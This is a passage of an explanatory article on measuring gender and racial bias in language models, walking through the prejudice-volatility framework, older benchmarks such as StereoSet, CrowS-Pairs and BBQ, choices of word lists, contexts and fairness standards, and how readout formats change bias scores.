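# Measuring social discrimination in language models by prejudice and volatility

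## Why one prompt or one average is not enough

Measuring social discrimination in a language model means measuring how its output changes with the social groups in the text. For example, a test might check whether the model continues a sentence about a surgeon with "he" and one about a nurse with "she", and how strongly it favors each pronoun. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues found gender stereotypes in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words in a program. Researchers have since written many tests for systems that produce whole sentences, and most of these tests end in a single score. But a model's output also depends on wording unrelated to the group, and partly on chance. A single prompt can therefore mislead, and so can an average over a thousand prompts, because it hides this variation. *Prejudice and Caprice* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proposes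 a way to include the variation in the measurement.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Stanford textbook slides describe generation in two steps. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the program then draws one at random according to those probabilities. The program adds that token to the text and repeats both steps. For example, after "The doctor said that", the model might give "he" a probability of 0.8 and "she" 0.2, counting only those two pronouns. Over many runs, about four continuations in five will then have "he". A researcher can read the 0.8 directly if the model's probabilities are available, and otherwise has to estimate it by running the same prompt many times.

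Temperature is a setting that reshapes the probabilities before the draw. The model gives each token a raw score, and the program divides every score by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the more likely tokens, and a temperature above 1 shifts it towards the rarer ones, as Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues explain in *Text Generation* (2024). In the doctor example, a temperature of 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, which raises "he" from 0.80 to 0.94. A temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.67. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most likely token, so "he" appears every time and a four-to-one preference looks absolute. Even then, a hosted model may answer the same request differently each time, a problem that the AI company Thinking Machines set out to fix in *Defeating Nondeterminism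 in LLM Inference*.

### Stereotypes, discrimination and harm

Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), in *StereoSet*, define a stereotype as an over-generalised belief about a particular group of people. The belief need not be hostile, as in "Asians are good at math". When they ran a sentiment classifier on the stereotypes in their data, it put 59% of them in a single class for positive and neutral statements.

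*Situated Data, Situated Systems* (2020) adopts Friedman and Nissenbaum's 1996 definition of biased computer systems as those that "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against some people to the advantage of others. Both adverbs make measurement difficult. "Unfairly" requires someone to choose a standard of fairness. "Systematically" fits a model that makes every nurse a woman better than it fits one that makes the nurse a woman in one sentence and a man in the next, although each of those sentences may be just as lopsided on its own. The UK government's *LLM Bias*, guidance for people who build with these models, also defines bias as systematic favouring. On a strict reading, both definitions would miss a preference that keeps changing direction.

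Researchers usually divide the resulting harms into allocational and representational, according to what the affected group loses. In *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues credit this distinction to 2017 work by Barocas and others and by Crawford. They describe allocational harm as an automated system distributing resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between social groups. Representational harm occurs when a system shows some groups in a less favourable light, demeans them, or fails to recognise that they exist. A screening program that ranks women's applications lower does allocational harm. If a model writes every engineer as "he", that is representational harm even if nobody loses a job as a result. Of the 146 papers on bias in language technology that they surveyed, 30 gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four proposed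 a technique to address it. Pronoun probabilities are evidence about representation, and further evidence is needed to show that a model affects who receives a loan.

### How the older tests arrive at one number

Three datasets shaped how models are scored. For StereoSet, crowdworkers wrote nearly 17,000 short contexts, each with a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an unrelated completion. The stereotype score of a term such as "housekeeper" is the percentage of its items in which the model gives the stereotype a higher likelihood than the anti-stereotype. Nadeem and colleagues average these scores over terms, and the ideal is 50. *CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) contains 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ only in the words for the group, with one sentence more stereotyping than the other. Its score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the more stereotyping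 sentence the higher likelihood. The ideal is again 50, and the three models tested, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, scored 60.5, 64.1 and 67.0. *BBQ* (Parrish and colleagues, 2021) is a set of questions about people from different groups. Some come with enough information to answer them, while others are ambiguous and the right answer is that nobody can tell.

According to *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026), BBQ remains the standard diagnostic. The paper explains that BBQ's score for ambiguous questions multiplies two factors: the share of questions on which the model names a group, and how far those answers lean towards the stereotype (twice the stereotyped share, minus one). Models that behave differently can therefore get the same score. A model that names a group in 10% of ambiguous questions and picks the stereotyped group every time scores 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A model that names a group in half of the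 questions and picks the stereotyped one in 60% of those also scores 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. A model that never names a group scores zero, whatever its associations. The score for questions with full information omits the first factor, but *Collective Bias Mitigation via Model Routing and Collaboration* (2026) uses only the ambiguous questions.

A score of 50 on the two older tests is similarly ambiguous. It can come from a model that is indifferent in every item, or from one that strongly prefers the stereotype in half of the items and strongly prefers the anti-stereotype in the other half. Nadeem and colleagues' description of an ideal model, one that "prefers an equal number of stereotypes and anti-stereotypes", allows for the second case. A percentage of items also ignores the strength of each preference, so 51 to 49 counts as much as 99 to 1. Nangia and colleagues recognized this and plotted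 how confident each model was in its choices. They wrote that an unbiased model should score 50 and have confidence values clustered tightly around zero, but later users of their dataset, *CrowS-Pairs*, have mostly quoted the percentage. The dataset also consists of short isolated sentences, and *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) notes that these can capture little of how bias depends on context.

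This cancelling happens in practice. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, compared ten models with 50 quantized copies, which store the model's numbers with fewer bits so they can run on cheaper hardware. They matched each answer from before compression with the one from after. Even where the overall bias score showed no statistically significant change, 13 to 14% of the answers flipped on BBQ and on an adapted implicit association test, and 21% flipped on a set of multi-turn conversations. Bias worsened by up to 18.6% for some groups and improved by up to 14.1% for others, so the average alone would have made many of the copies look equivalent to the originals. Answers with high uncertainty, where the model's probabilities had been close to even, changed 10 to 20% of the time, while confident answers changed less than 2% of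 the time on most datasets.

### The same nurse in two sentences

Even without compression, the same model can show opposite gender associations in two harmless sentences. Liu, Yang and colleagues give an example in *Bias and Volatility*, the slides for the published version of their framework. After "The nurse found that", the model assigns 88% of the probability to female-oriented words, but after "The nurse announced that", it assigns 97% to male-oriented words.

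Their slide doesn't name a model, so the pair is an illustration rather than a finding about a particular system. A tester would report that the model links nurses with women after trying only the first sentence, and the reverse after trying only the second. If the remaining probability in each case goes to the other gender, the male share is 0.12 in the first sentence and 0.97 in the second. The average is 0.545, which is close to an even split even though each sentence is heavily skewed toward one gender.

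Liu and colleagues found shifts of this kind in BERT, a 2018 model that fills in missing words. They put six occupations into ten templates, which are sentences with slots for the words under test. For "stylist", the model's guess was masculine in "The stylist explained that" and feminine in "The stylist confirmed that", although there is no obvious reason for the change of verb to affect gender.

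### Mean, variance and expected value

In an example from the same work, two models each assign a probability to "male" in three contexts. A context is the text around the group and the attribute in a test. An unbiased model would give 0.5 in every context.

| | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 | Mean | Variance | Average distance from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady model | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.10 |
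| Changeable model | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.015 | 0.10 |

Judged only by its mean, the ordinary average, the changeable model is perfectly fair. The variance measures spread and is the average of the squared distances from the mean. It is (0 + 0.0225 + 0.0225) / 3 = 0.015 for the changeable model and zero for the steady model. The last column gives each model's average distance from 0.5, regardless of direction. The two models tie on this figure, so it cannot by itself distinguish a constant lean from a shifting one. Liu and colleagues conclude that a measure of discrimination has to account for both the average and the variation, and be able to distinguish between them.

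An expected value is a mean that weights each case by how often it occurs. Suppose the third context made up half of real use and the other two a quarter each. The changeable model's expected probability for "male" would then be 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.5375, and it would no longer appear fair, even though the model itself had not changed. Whoever picks the contexts and their weights can therefore considerably influence the result.

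### Groups, contexts and repeated answers

"Variation" can mean several things in this field, and mixing them up causes much confusion. Variation between groups is the gap in how the model treats, say, women and men in the same context, such as 0.88 against 0.12 after "The nurse found that". Tests of discrimination are meant to measure this gap. Variation between contexts is the change in the gap when the surrounding text changes, for example from "found" to "announced". Variation between repeated answers, usually called sampling noise, occurs when the prompt stays identical but the random draw differs.

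Liu and colleagues object to picturing a model's bias as one weighted coin tossed the same way in every context. Repeating a prompt is like tossing the same coin again. A hundred draws after "The nurse found that", at temperature 1, will give roughly 88 female words and 12 male ones, but the underlying probability stays the same. Changing the context changes that probability, like switching to a different coin.

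Single answers can hide the swap. If a tester draws one word after each of the two nurse sentences, the chance that both words have the same gender is 0.88 × 0.03 + 0.12 × 0.97, or about 14%. In those cases, the tester would see no effect of context even though the effect is very large. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make, because two different answers to the same prompt can look like a change of stereotype when they are only random draws from the same probabilities.

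*Bias and Volatility* calculates its measures from the model's probabilities across varied contexts, so randomness in sampling the model's outputs does not affect them. The abstract's wording can obscure this, because the "randomness" of stereotypes and "inconsistent generative behavior" sound like sampling noise.

### The framework's names, and the order of the work

Researchers at Tsinghua University, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the China University of Petroleum in Beijing first posted the framework in 2024 as the Prejudice-Caprice Framework, then published it at NeurIPS that year as the Bias-Volatility Framework. It is also called the Prejudice-Volatility Framework. Under all three names, it splits a model's total discrimination risk into two parts. Prejudice risk, called "bias risk" in the NeurIPS version, is the part that remains when one averages over contexts first.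 Volatility risk, called "caprice risk" in the first version, is the rest, which comes from leanings that change with the context. In the twelve models the researchers tested, prejudice risk was mostly much larger than volatility risk, so the case for measuring volatility does not depend on it being large in every model.

The researcher first decides, by judgment, which groups to compare, which attribute to link them with, and what an unbiased model would do. The researcher then collects contexts, estimates how often each occurs, and compares the model's probabilities in each one with the unbiased standard. This gives a distribution of stereotypes, where older tests gave a single score. The researcher uses a criterion to convert each stereotype into a risk, and then splits the risk into prejudice and volatility. Liu and colleagues stop there, but before drawing any conclusion about the model,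 a careful tester also rewords the contexts to see whether the result holds and estimates how much of it could be due to chance in the sample of contexts and answers.

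## Choosing the groups, the contexts and the standard of fairness

The same model can look fair or heavily biased depending on which words, sentences and fairness standard the researcher chooses, so a published score means little unless the reader knows those choices.

### Words for occupations, genders and races

Liu and colleagues use X for the variable in the prompt and Y for the variable whose probabilities they read from the model. In their main experiments, X is occupation and Y is gender or race. The test therefore measures how likely a model is to assign each gender to a nurse, which is different from how likely it is to assign each job to a woman. For example, a model could make nearly every nurse a woman and still give most women other jobs.

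The occupation list in the first version of the framework has more than 200 entries, and many of them are not occupations. It includes "client", "committee", "retired", "non", "ii" and the misspelling "assitant", which look like single words cut out of job titles. It also includes "waitress", "stewardess", "salesman" and "chairman", although Liu and colleagues describe the terms as gender-neutral. The framework therefore counts a stereotype when a model continues "The waitress said that" with "she", although the model has only followed the meaning of the word. "Waiter", "waitress" and "host" appear both as occupations and as gender words.

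Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, filtered their list more strictly. They started with 284 job titles from earlier research, removed entries such as "retiree" and "mobster", and kept the 84 that occur at least 500 times in one of the model's training sets. From these they picked 15 that cover a wide range of female workforce shares. They also considered preliminary runs of the model when picking, so the 15 are not a neutral sample of jobs.

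For gender, Liu and colleagues use two lists of 40 words, one with words such as "he", "son" and "king", and the other with words such as "she", "daughter" and "queen". They add up the model's probabilities for the words on one list and divide by the total for both lists. "Canary" is on both lists, so it adds the same amount to each side and pulls the result towards an even split. The effect is slight because a model will hardly ever continue "The nurse said that" with "canary". Pronouns account for most of the probability in that context, and they cause a bigger problem. In "The nurse said that he was stable", "he" is probably the patient, but the framework still counts the word as evidence that the nurse is a man.

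The lists also leave out "they". Suppose a model gives "they" a probability of 0.60, "he" 0.02 and "she" 0.01. The framework drops the 0.60 and reports a male share of 0.02 / 0.03, or 67%, even though "they" is far more likely than "he" or "she". Liu and colleagues acknowledge that gender is not binary and say they kept two categories for consistency with earlier research. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) counts "they". Across 22 models, it reports that "they" was underused for both male- and female-oriented jobs, and that no model produced neopronouns (newer gender-neutral pronouns such as "xe") unless the prompt already contained them.

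The race lists are much shorter: "white"; "black" and "african"; "asian"; "hispanic" and "latino"; and "indian". "White" and "black" are also ordinary colour words. "Indian" can mean a person from India or a Native American, so its category mixes the two populations. Two categories collect probability from two words, and the other three from only one. "Latina" is missing, so a model that describes a nurse as Latina adds nothing to the Hispanic total.

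### Mining contexts from Wikipedia

Liu and colleagues did not want crowdworkers or another language model to write their test sentences, because the writers' own biases would come along with them. They extracted templates from existing text instead:

1. They sampled 10,000 Wikipedia articles at random and discarded every sentence without a word from the gender lists.
2. They kept a sentence only if the gendered word modified the subject or referred to the same person as the subject, which linguists call coreference. "Detective Smith said he would leave no stone unturned" qualifies, because "he" is Detective Smith.
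3. Using software that analyses grammar, they reduced each sentence to the predicate between the two, here "said". This skeleton leaves out adjectives and adverbs that might hint at a gender.
4. They put the verbs into the past tense and added "that" after reporting verbs, so that "says", "said" and "said that" count as one template, "The [X] said that [Y]".
5. They counted how often each template occurred and divided by the total count to get its weight.

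The researchers had hoped to use only sentences that contained both an occupation and a gendered word, but found too few. The weights therefore reflect Wikipedia's descriptions of people in general. For example, "announced that" has the same weight for a nurse as for a chief executive, although chief executives presumably announce things more often.

These are the ten most frequent gender templates. The shares are of these ten only, since the published list stops there.

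| Template | Count | Share of the ten |
|---|---|---|
| The [X] said that [Y] | 2,142 | 42.0% |
| The [X] stated that [Y] | 856 | 16.8% |
| The [X] announced that [Y] | 641 | 12.6% |
| The [X] claimed that [Y] | 438 | 8.6% |
| The [X] wrote that [Y] | 246 | 4.8% |
| The [X] revealed that [Y] | 179 | 3.5% |
| The [X] believed that [Y] | 178 | 3.5% |
| The [X] explained that [Y] | 175 | 3.4% |
| The [X] admitted that [Y] | 144 | 2.8% |
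| The [X] felt that [Y] | 105 | 2.1% |

All ten report what somebody said, wrote or thought, and the first three make up 71% of the total. None of them shows anyone at work, for example examining a patient or signing a contract. Volatility in this test is therefore mostly variation between reporting verbs. That makes the test strict in one way, because "stated" and "announced" are so close in meaning that there is little reason for the model's choice of gender to change. But the test provides little evidence of how the model would behave across a job reference, a medical note and a short story.

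The weighting of the templates also affects the average. Suppose a model gives male words 0.3 after "said that" and 0.7 after each of the other nine verbs. With the Wikipedia weights, its average is 0.42 × 0.3 + 0.58 × 0.7 = 0.53, which looks close to fair. If each template counted equally, the average would be 0.66.

Liu and colleagues assume that the mined distribution differs little from the contexts in which people use language models. This is hard to accept for a chatbot, because users ask for advice, letters and code, whereas an encyclopedia reports in the third person what named people said. The assumption is more reasonable for BERT, which was trained on this kind of text and isn't used for chat. The published version also mines books, conversations, textbooks and web pages, which tests whether the choice of corpus matters but not whether any of these corpora resembles real requests.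 A company with usage logs could count the contexts directly.

The race templates are worse than the gender templates. Race words in running text are usually adjectives, so Liu and colleagues collected sentences with a profession as the subject, extracted the skeletons, and rearranged them so that the race word comes last. The most frequent are "The [X], who played a role, is [Y]", with 749 occurrences, and "The [X], who referred to, is [Y]", with 715. Less frequent ones include "who was possible" (545) and "who took place" (373). "The nurse, who took place, is" makes no sense, so a model's probabilities after it are weak evidence about how the model describes nurses. For this reason alone, the framework's racial scores deserve much less confidence than its gender scores.

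### Equal probabilities or workforce shares

The reference probability is the probability a model must give a group to count as unbiased. Liu and colleagues set it equal for all groups, so each of two genders gets 0.5 and each of five races gets 0.2. The main alternative is to use each group's share of the people who do a given job. According to Data USA's *Registered nurses*, 87.8% of registered nurses in the United States in 2024 were women.

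The two nurse sentences from the previous section give opposite readings under these standards.

| Probability for women | Distance from 0.5 | Distance from 0.878 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 ("found that") | +0.380 | +0.002 |
| 0.03 ("announced that") | −0.470 | −0.848 |
| 0.455 (average of the two) | −0.045 | −0.423 |
| 0.50 (a model that never leans) | 0 | −0.378 |

Under the equal standard, the first sentence is strongly stereotyped and the average is nearly fair. The workforce standard reverses these results, so the first sentence is almost exactly right and the average leans heavily towards men. A model that always answers 0.5 is perfect under the equal standard but badly wrong under the workforce standard.

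Comparing a model's output with workforce shares can also reveal a skew that an equal split hides. If women hold 30% of the posts in some job and half of the model's characters in that job are women, the model matches an equal split but overrepresents women relative to the workforce. In the study by Gadhia and colleagues, a small open model called OLMo 3 wrote stories about workers whose gender the prompt did not mention. Women made up a larger share of its characters than of workers in 2025 US labour statistics, except in heavily male occupations.

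*More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) compares generated stories with US workforce shares and with ratings, collected by psychologists in 2003, of how strongly people associate each job with a gender. Women made up more than 80% of the characters in 35 of 106 occupations, and men in only five. Unlike the other two standards, the ratings show whether a model shares people's stereotypes, so matching them would not make it fair.

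A workforce standard also needs a country and a year. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026), which tests translation from Basque into Spanish and French, uses figures from Lanbide, the Basque public employment service. Three systems, among them GPT 5, produced Spanish gender forms that correlated moderately with the local workforce (above 0.4, where 1 is a perfect correlation), but all the systems tested favoured masculine forms overall. Both results are possible because a model could shift every occupation towards men by the same amount without changing the correlation. Anyone who uses the workforce standard should therefore also report how far the model's output is from the real shares.

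The job categories in the statistics rarely match the words in the prompt. "Registered nurses" is narrower than "nurse", and Gadhia and colleagues had to match "scientist" to a category that covers life, physical and social science occupations.

The argument for using workforce shares as the standard is that a model should describe the world accurately. This is convincing when someone asks for a forecast or a realistic sample of hospital staff. It is much weaker for a sentence about one unnamed nurse, where nothing in the text calls for a gender and a model that always picks the more likely one will never refer to a nurse as male. For pronouns, equal probabilities seem the better default, as long as nobody treats the distance from 0.5 as a factual error.

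### Separating the world's disparities from the model's

Both standards compare two numbers and cannot show where a difference comes from. Plečko (2026), in *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, splits a disparity into three parts according to how it arises, once for survey data and once for the model. The direct effect is the gap that remains between two groups when everything else stays fixed. The indirect effect runs through things that group membership influences, such as education and income. The spurious effect comes from background differences, such as one group being younger on average. With the signs Plečko uses for reporting, the three effects add up to the total gap.

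Plečko then replaces parts of the real data with the model's output, one step at a time. In the marijuana study, the survey first supplies everything about a person except the outcome, and the model generates whether that person smokes the drug every month. In the next step, the survey supplies only race, sex and age, and the model also generates education and income. In the last step, the model generates everything about the person. At each step, the model writes short stories, and a second language model extracts the facts from them. Comparing the steps shows which parts of the model's output changed the gap.

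Plečko tested ten open models on data from 8,192 people in each of three US surveys, covering marijuana use, diabetes and salary. Two of the results are below, in percentage points. A positive figure means a higher rate among Black and Hispanic people than among White people, and each total is the sum of its three parts.

| | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marijuana use, survey | −3.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 | −1.8 |
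| Marijuana use, Gemma 3 27B | 4.3 | −0.4 | 6.7 | 10.6 |
| Diabetes, survey | 5.7 | 2.7 | −5.2 | 3.2 |
| Diabetes, Qwen 3.5 27B | −1.8 | −6.3 | −1.6 | −9.7 |

With sex, age, education and income held fixed, minority respondents used marijuana less than White respondents, but in Gemma's stories they used it more. This is a false stereotype, and neither of the simpler standards would have isolated it. Qwen reversed the direct and indirect effects for diabetes, so White people had the higher risk in its stories. Across all three surveys, Plečko examined the effects that put minorities or women at a disadvantage in reality. Depending on the model, 15 to 44% of these effects became larger, 7 to 44% changed direction, and the rest shrank.

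The method depends on a causal diagram that a person has to draw, and a different diagram can give a different split. It also does not cover inferences from effect to cause, such as inferring sex from salary. The pronoun test involves this kind of inference, because gender may influence which job a person takes and the model has to predict gender from the job.

Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026), in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, extend the approach to such questions. They argue that a model that matched the real world would reproduce its disparities, while equalising the groups would erase differences that a user may want to keep. Their system lets the user choose which effects to remove from a statistical model of the population, then calculates probabilities in the adjusted population. The user can exempt an effect that operates through education, for example,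 as a "business necessity", a legal term for a factor that a decision-maker may justifiably use even though it affects groups differently.

This causal analysis clarifies the choice between 0.5 and 0.878, although Okanović and colleagues do not apply it to pronouns. If a researcher removed every link between sex and nursing, the expected share of women among nurses would fall to their share of the population, which is about half. If the researcher removed no links, it would stay at 87.8%. The two standards are close to the ends of a range, and choosing a point between them means deciding which reasons for most nurses being women are acceptable. Researchers still have to make that decision themselves, but causal analysis makes it explicit.

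### When the test sentence names the group

Plečko's prompts state each person's race, as in "For a White person, of female sex, age 24". English writers seldom do this for White people. They write "a Black president" but just "a president" when the president is White, and leave the reader to assume the race. Linguists call the form with the extra word "marked". Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, suspect that this habit distorts an entire family of bias tests.

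In a counterfactual test, the researcher changes only the group word in a text and checks whether the model's answer changes. Kohankhaki and colleagues used this test on the task of classifying sentences as negative, neutral or positive, with six groups: American Indian, Asian, African American, Hispanic, Pacific Islander and White. They used three sets of sentences. The first has 3,300 examples made from general templates such as "It was a splendid show of [race] heritage", and the second has 5,555 short statements about a person. The third has 48,840 descriptions of occupations from Wikipedia with a race inserted, such as "A [race] cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics". Every sentence in the third set is neutral, so any other answer is an error.

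They trained models from the RoBERTa, OPT, Llama and Mistral families on film-review sentences, five times each, and measured how far each group's error rate was from the six-group average. On the general templates, most models mistook harmless sentences for negative ones significantly more often when the text said "White". On those templates and the occupation descriptions, every model was also less likely to mistake a "White" sentence for a positive one. The statements about people gave a similar but weaker pattern. So did an experiment that asked models for the sentiment without this training, which suggests that the training was not the cause.

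Kohankhaki and colleagues think these results are more likely to come from models misreading unusual sentences than from prejudice against White people. Writers tend not to specify that someone is White, so the word makes a sentence unusual. In support, they found similar patterns for "heterosexual" and "male", which writers also tend to leave unsaid. But they have not tested the explanation directly, which would probably require training a model from scratch on text that names every group equally often.

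If they are right, the problem extends beyond the surprising result. African American text often showed the same pattern, which many readers would accept as ordinary racial bias. A researcher who rejects the test when it finds bias against White people can't trust it when it finds bias against Black people. The occupation set also shows that using natural sentences doesn't solve the problem if someone has inserted a group word into them.

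Researchers had criticized these tests before this study. As Kohankhaki and colleagues recount, Blodgett and others examined four datasets in 2021, including StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, and found poor definitions, logical failures and sentences that sounded unnatural because they named a trait people usually leave unstated. In 2022 Delobelle and others found that measures of bias inside a model agreed poorly with each other and with bias in practical tasks, partly because of badly designed templates. *Compared to What?* (2026) adds that paired tests implicitly assume any difference in the output comes from the group, and proposes baselines to check how much of it comes from changing the input at all.

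The gender test of Liu and colleagues avoids the marking problem because the prompt names only an occupation and the gender appears in the answer, but their race test does not avoid it. After "The nurse, who came, is", a model trained on ordinary English may give "white" a low probability only because writers rarely mention it, and the framework would count the shortfall from 0.2 as a stereotype.

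Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest testing "a CEO" alongside "a White CEO", though they concede that text without a group word probably represents a mixture of groups. They would prefer to take group membership from outside the text, such as from what the writers say about themselves. Gadhia and colleagues let the model supply the gender in a story of up to 300 words, reasoning that people use models in a similar way. But a finished story has no slot from which to read a probability, so somebody has to work out the character's gender afterwards.

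## Reading the model's answers

Once the contexts are fixed, the researcher must choose which part of the model's output to use as data. This part, the readout, can be a token's probability, an option picked from a list, a rating, or free text that somebody has coded. The same model can look biased in one readout and nearly neutral in another.

### Adding up token probabilities

Written as a formula, the share that Liu and colleagues calculate from their word lists is:

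p(y | x, c) = (sum of p̂(v | x, c) over the words v on the list for y) / (sum of p̂(w | x, c) over the words w on all the lists)

Here x is the occupation, c is the context, y is an attribute such as "male", and p̂ is the probability the model gives to a single word. Suppose that after "The nurse said that" a model gives "he" a probability of 0.10, "his" 0.02, "she" 0.28, and the other gendered words almost none. The male total is 0.12 and the total for both genders is 0.40, so the male share is 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.30.

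The other 0.60 drops out of the calculation, as "they" did in the earlier example. How much drops out can differ enormously between models:

| | "he" | "she" | All gendered words | Male share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 30% |
| Model B | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.01 | 30% |

The formula gives the two models the same score, although model A continues with a gendered word nine times in ten and model B once in a hundred. Model B's score is also very sensitive to small changes in probability. Moving 0.004 of probability from "she" to "he" would raise the male share from 30% to 70% in model B, but only from 30.0% to 30.4% in model A.

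The simplest remedy is to publish the total probability of the relevant words next to each group's share of it. *GRADIEND* (2025), which reads gender from the first names a model predicts, treats the combined probability of male and female names as the proportion of meaningful predictions. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) ran a similar check on choices such as red or blue. Nearly all the chat models it tested put more probability on the relevant words than their base versions, which had not been trained to follow instructions.

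Those prompts gave the model a choice between named options. Without such a choice, a chat model may give nearly all the probability to a stock opening. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that the instruction-trained version of Gemma 4 31B gave a single opening token a probability of 0.995 on school maths questions. If a chat model gave "It" the same probability when it replied to an unfinished sentence about a nurse, all the gendered words together would have a probability of at most 0.005.

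The tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, usually has separate entries for "Male" at the start of a text and "Male" after a space. *Guilt by Association* (2026) therefore adds up the probabilities of both forms, with and without capitals. It then takes the logarithm of the ratio of female to male probability and compares the result for a test prompt with that for a control prompt. Like a share, this ratio doesn't show how much probability the model gives to the two answers in total, because 0.63 / 0.27 and 0.007 / 0.003 are the same ratio. For words that span several tokens, *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025) uses the joint probability. If the tokenizer splits "stepfather" into "step", with probability 0.02, and then "father", with probability 0.30, the word gets 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006. The first token alone wouldn't distinguish it from "stepmother".

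The answers also depend on the type of model. A left-to-right model such as GPT-2 predicts the next token from the text before it. A masked model such as BERT or RoBERTa fills a gap using the words on both sides. In "The nurse said that [gap] was pregnant", only a masked model can use "pregnant" to fill the gap. Liu and colleagues put the gendered word at the end of the template so that they can apply one formula to both types. But a masked model may then treat the gap as the last word of a finished text, and "The nurse said that she" is odd as a complete sentence. Small differences between the two types in a ranking are therefore somewhat suspect.

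### When probabilities are missing or misleading

Many commercial models don't reveal their token probabilities. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message that these are "not supported with reasoning models". Another user reported in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that both models returned them with reasoning switched off, but returned an empty list when the answer also had to follow a fixed data format. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a developer describes how Google's interface for Gemini 2.0 Flash similarly rejected a request for them. Access to a reasoning model's probabilities would not solve the problem by itself, because the model writes out its working before it answers, and the token straight after the prompt is part of that working.

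Even where token probabilities are available, they may not match the answer the user reads. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the most probable first token on multiple-choice questions with the answer that instruction-trained models then wrote. The two were badly mismatched, especially on sensitive topics, where models are likely to refuse. For example, a model can rank "B" above "A" and "C" and still begin its answer with "I'm sorry". *Look at the Text* (2024) found that the written answers were also more robust to changes in the question. For Mistral, the only model whose first token agreed with its text, the two were about equally robust.

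Reading a chat model's written answers is usually the safer choice, and for many closed models it is the only one. The researcher then has to estimate the probabilities from repeated answers, which adds sampling noise when there are few answers.

### Multiple choice, rating scales and free text

Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested how much the form of the answer matters. They took 360 gender questions from BBQ, half of them ambiguous, and put them to three small open models in three formats:

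- In the multiple-choice format, the model chose between a man, a woman and "unknown". The researchers used all six orders of the options.
- In the rating format, the model rated its agreement with a statement such as "The boy is bad at math". The scales had 2, 4, 5, 9 or 10 points and ran in both directions.
- In the free-text format, the model answered in its own words, once with an instruction to explain its reasoning and once with an instruction not to. A larger model, Qwen2.5 32B, then matched each answer to one of the original options.

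Each model answered every version ten times at a temperature of 0.7, which gave 21,600 multiple-choice answers, 72,000 ratings and 7,200 free-text answers per model. The table gives the bias scores for the ambiguous questions, with the share of neutral answers in brackets. Scores range from −100 (always against the stereotype) to +100 (always with it).

| | Multiple choice | Rating scale | Free text |
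|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +16.4 (63.5%) | +2.8 (21.8%) | +1.4 (97.5%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +15.7 (50.1%) | +2.5 (42.5%) | +7.9 (80.8%) |
| Gemma 3 12B | +10.8 (79.0%) | −0.1 (39.4%) | +9.2 (66.3%) |

Mistral is the most biased of the three models in multiple choice and the least biased in free text. Its score falls mostly because it rarely names anyone in free text. Dividing each score by the share of answers that name someone gives the lean of those answers alone. Mistral named a person in 36.5% of its multiple-choice answers, with a lean of roughly 16.4 / 36.5 = 0.45. In free text it named a person in only 2.5%, with a lean of about 1.4 / 2.5 = 0.56. So when Mistral did name someone in free text, it favoured the stereotype at least as strongly as in multiple choice. This may not matter to a user who never sees one of those answers, but it would be wrong to conclude from the lower score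 that the association has gone.

The rating scales hide bias in another way. Gemma's score of −0.1 looks perfectly fair, but 24.4% of its ratings on ambiguous questions agreed strongly with the stereotype, and about as many were equally strong in the opposite direction. For Mistral, 34.7% agreed strongly. People often choose the middle of a scale when they don't know, but these models seldom did. Merzlyakova and colleagues point out that strong disagreement with "The boy is bad at math" may express a belief about boys or only reject a statement that the text doesn't support. Ratings also let a model agree both that the boy is bad at math and that the girl is, which multiple choice doesn't allow.

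Multiple-choice scores depend on the order of the options. On questions with words such as "man" and "woman", Mistral scored +7.4 when the order was unknown, male, female, and +30.7 when it was male, unknown, female. That gap is wider than the gap between any two models in the multiple-choice column. The effect of order also differs by model. Mistral and Llama chose neutral answers most often when "unknown" came first, while Gemma did so when it came last.

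The three models are small, and larger ones may react less to the format. The study is good evidence that format can reverse a ranking, but only weak evidence of how often this happens. It found a similar reversal on 158 gender-related questions from US opinion surveys. Mistral's answers were closest to the public's in multiple choice and furthest on rating scales, while the opposite was true of Gemma's.

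The right answer format depends on how the model will be used. Multiple choice is the relevant test for a product that makes the model pick a candidate from a list, and free text is the relevant test for a writing assistant. Free text also shows things that a selected option can't, such as explanations that contradict the choice they are meant to justify, but somebody has to read it.

### Judge models

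Most human coders can't get through thousands of free-text answers, so researchers use a second language model, called a judge, to code them. The judge receives each answer with a question about it and a set of permitted codes. For example, it might decide whether a story describes the surgeon as a man, a woman or neither.

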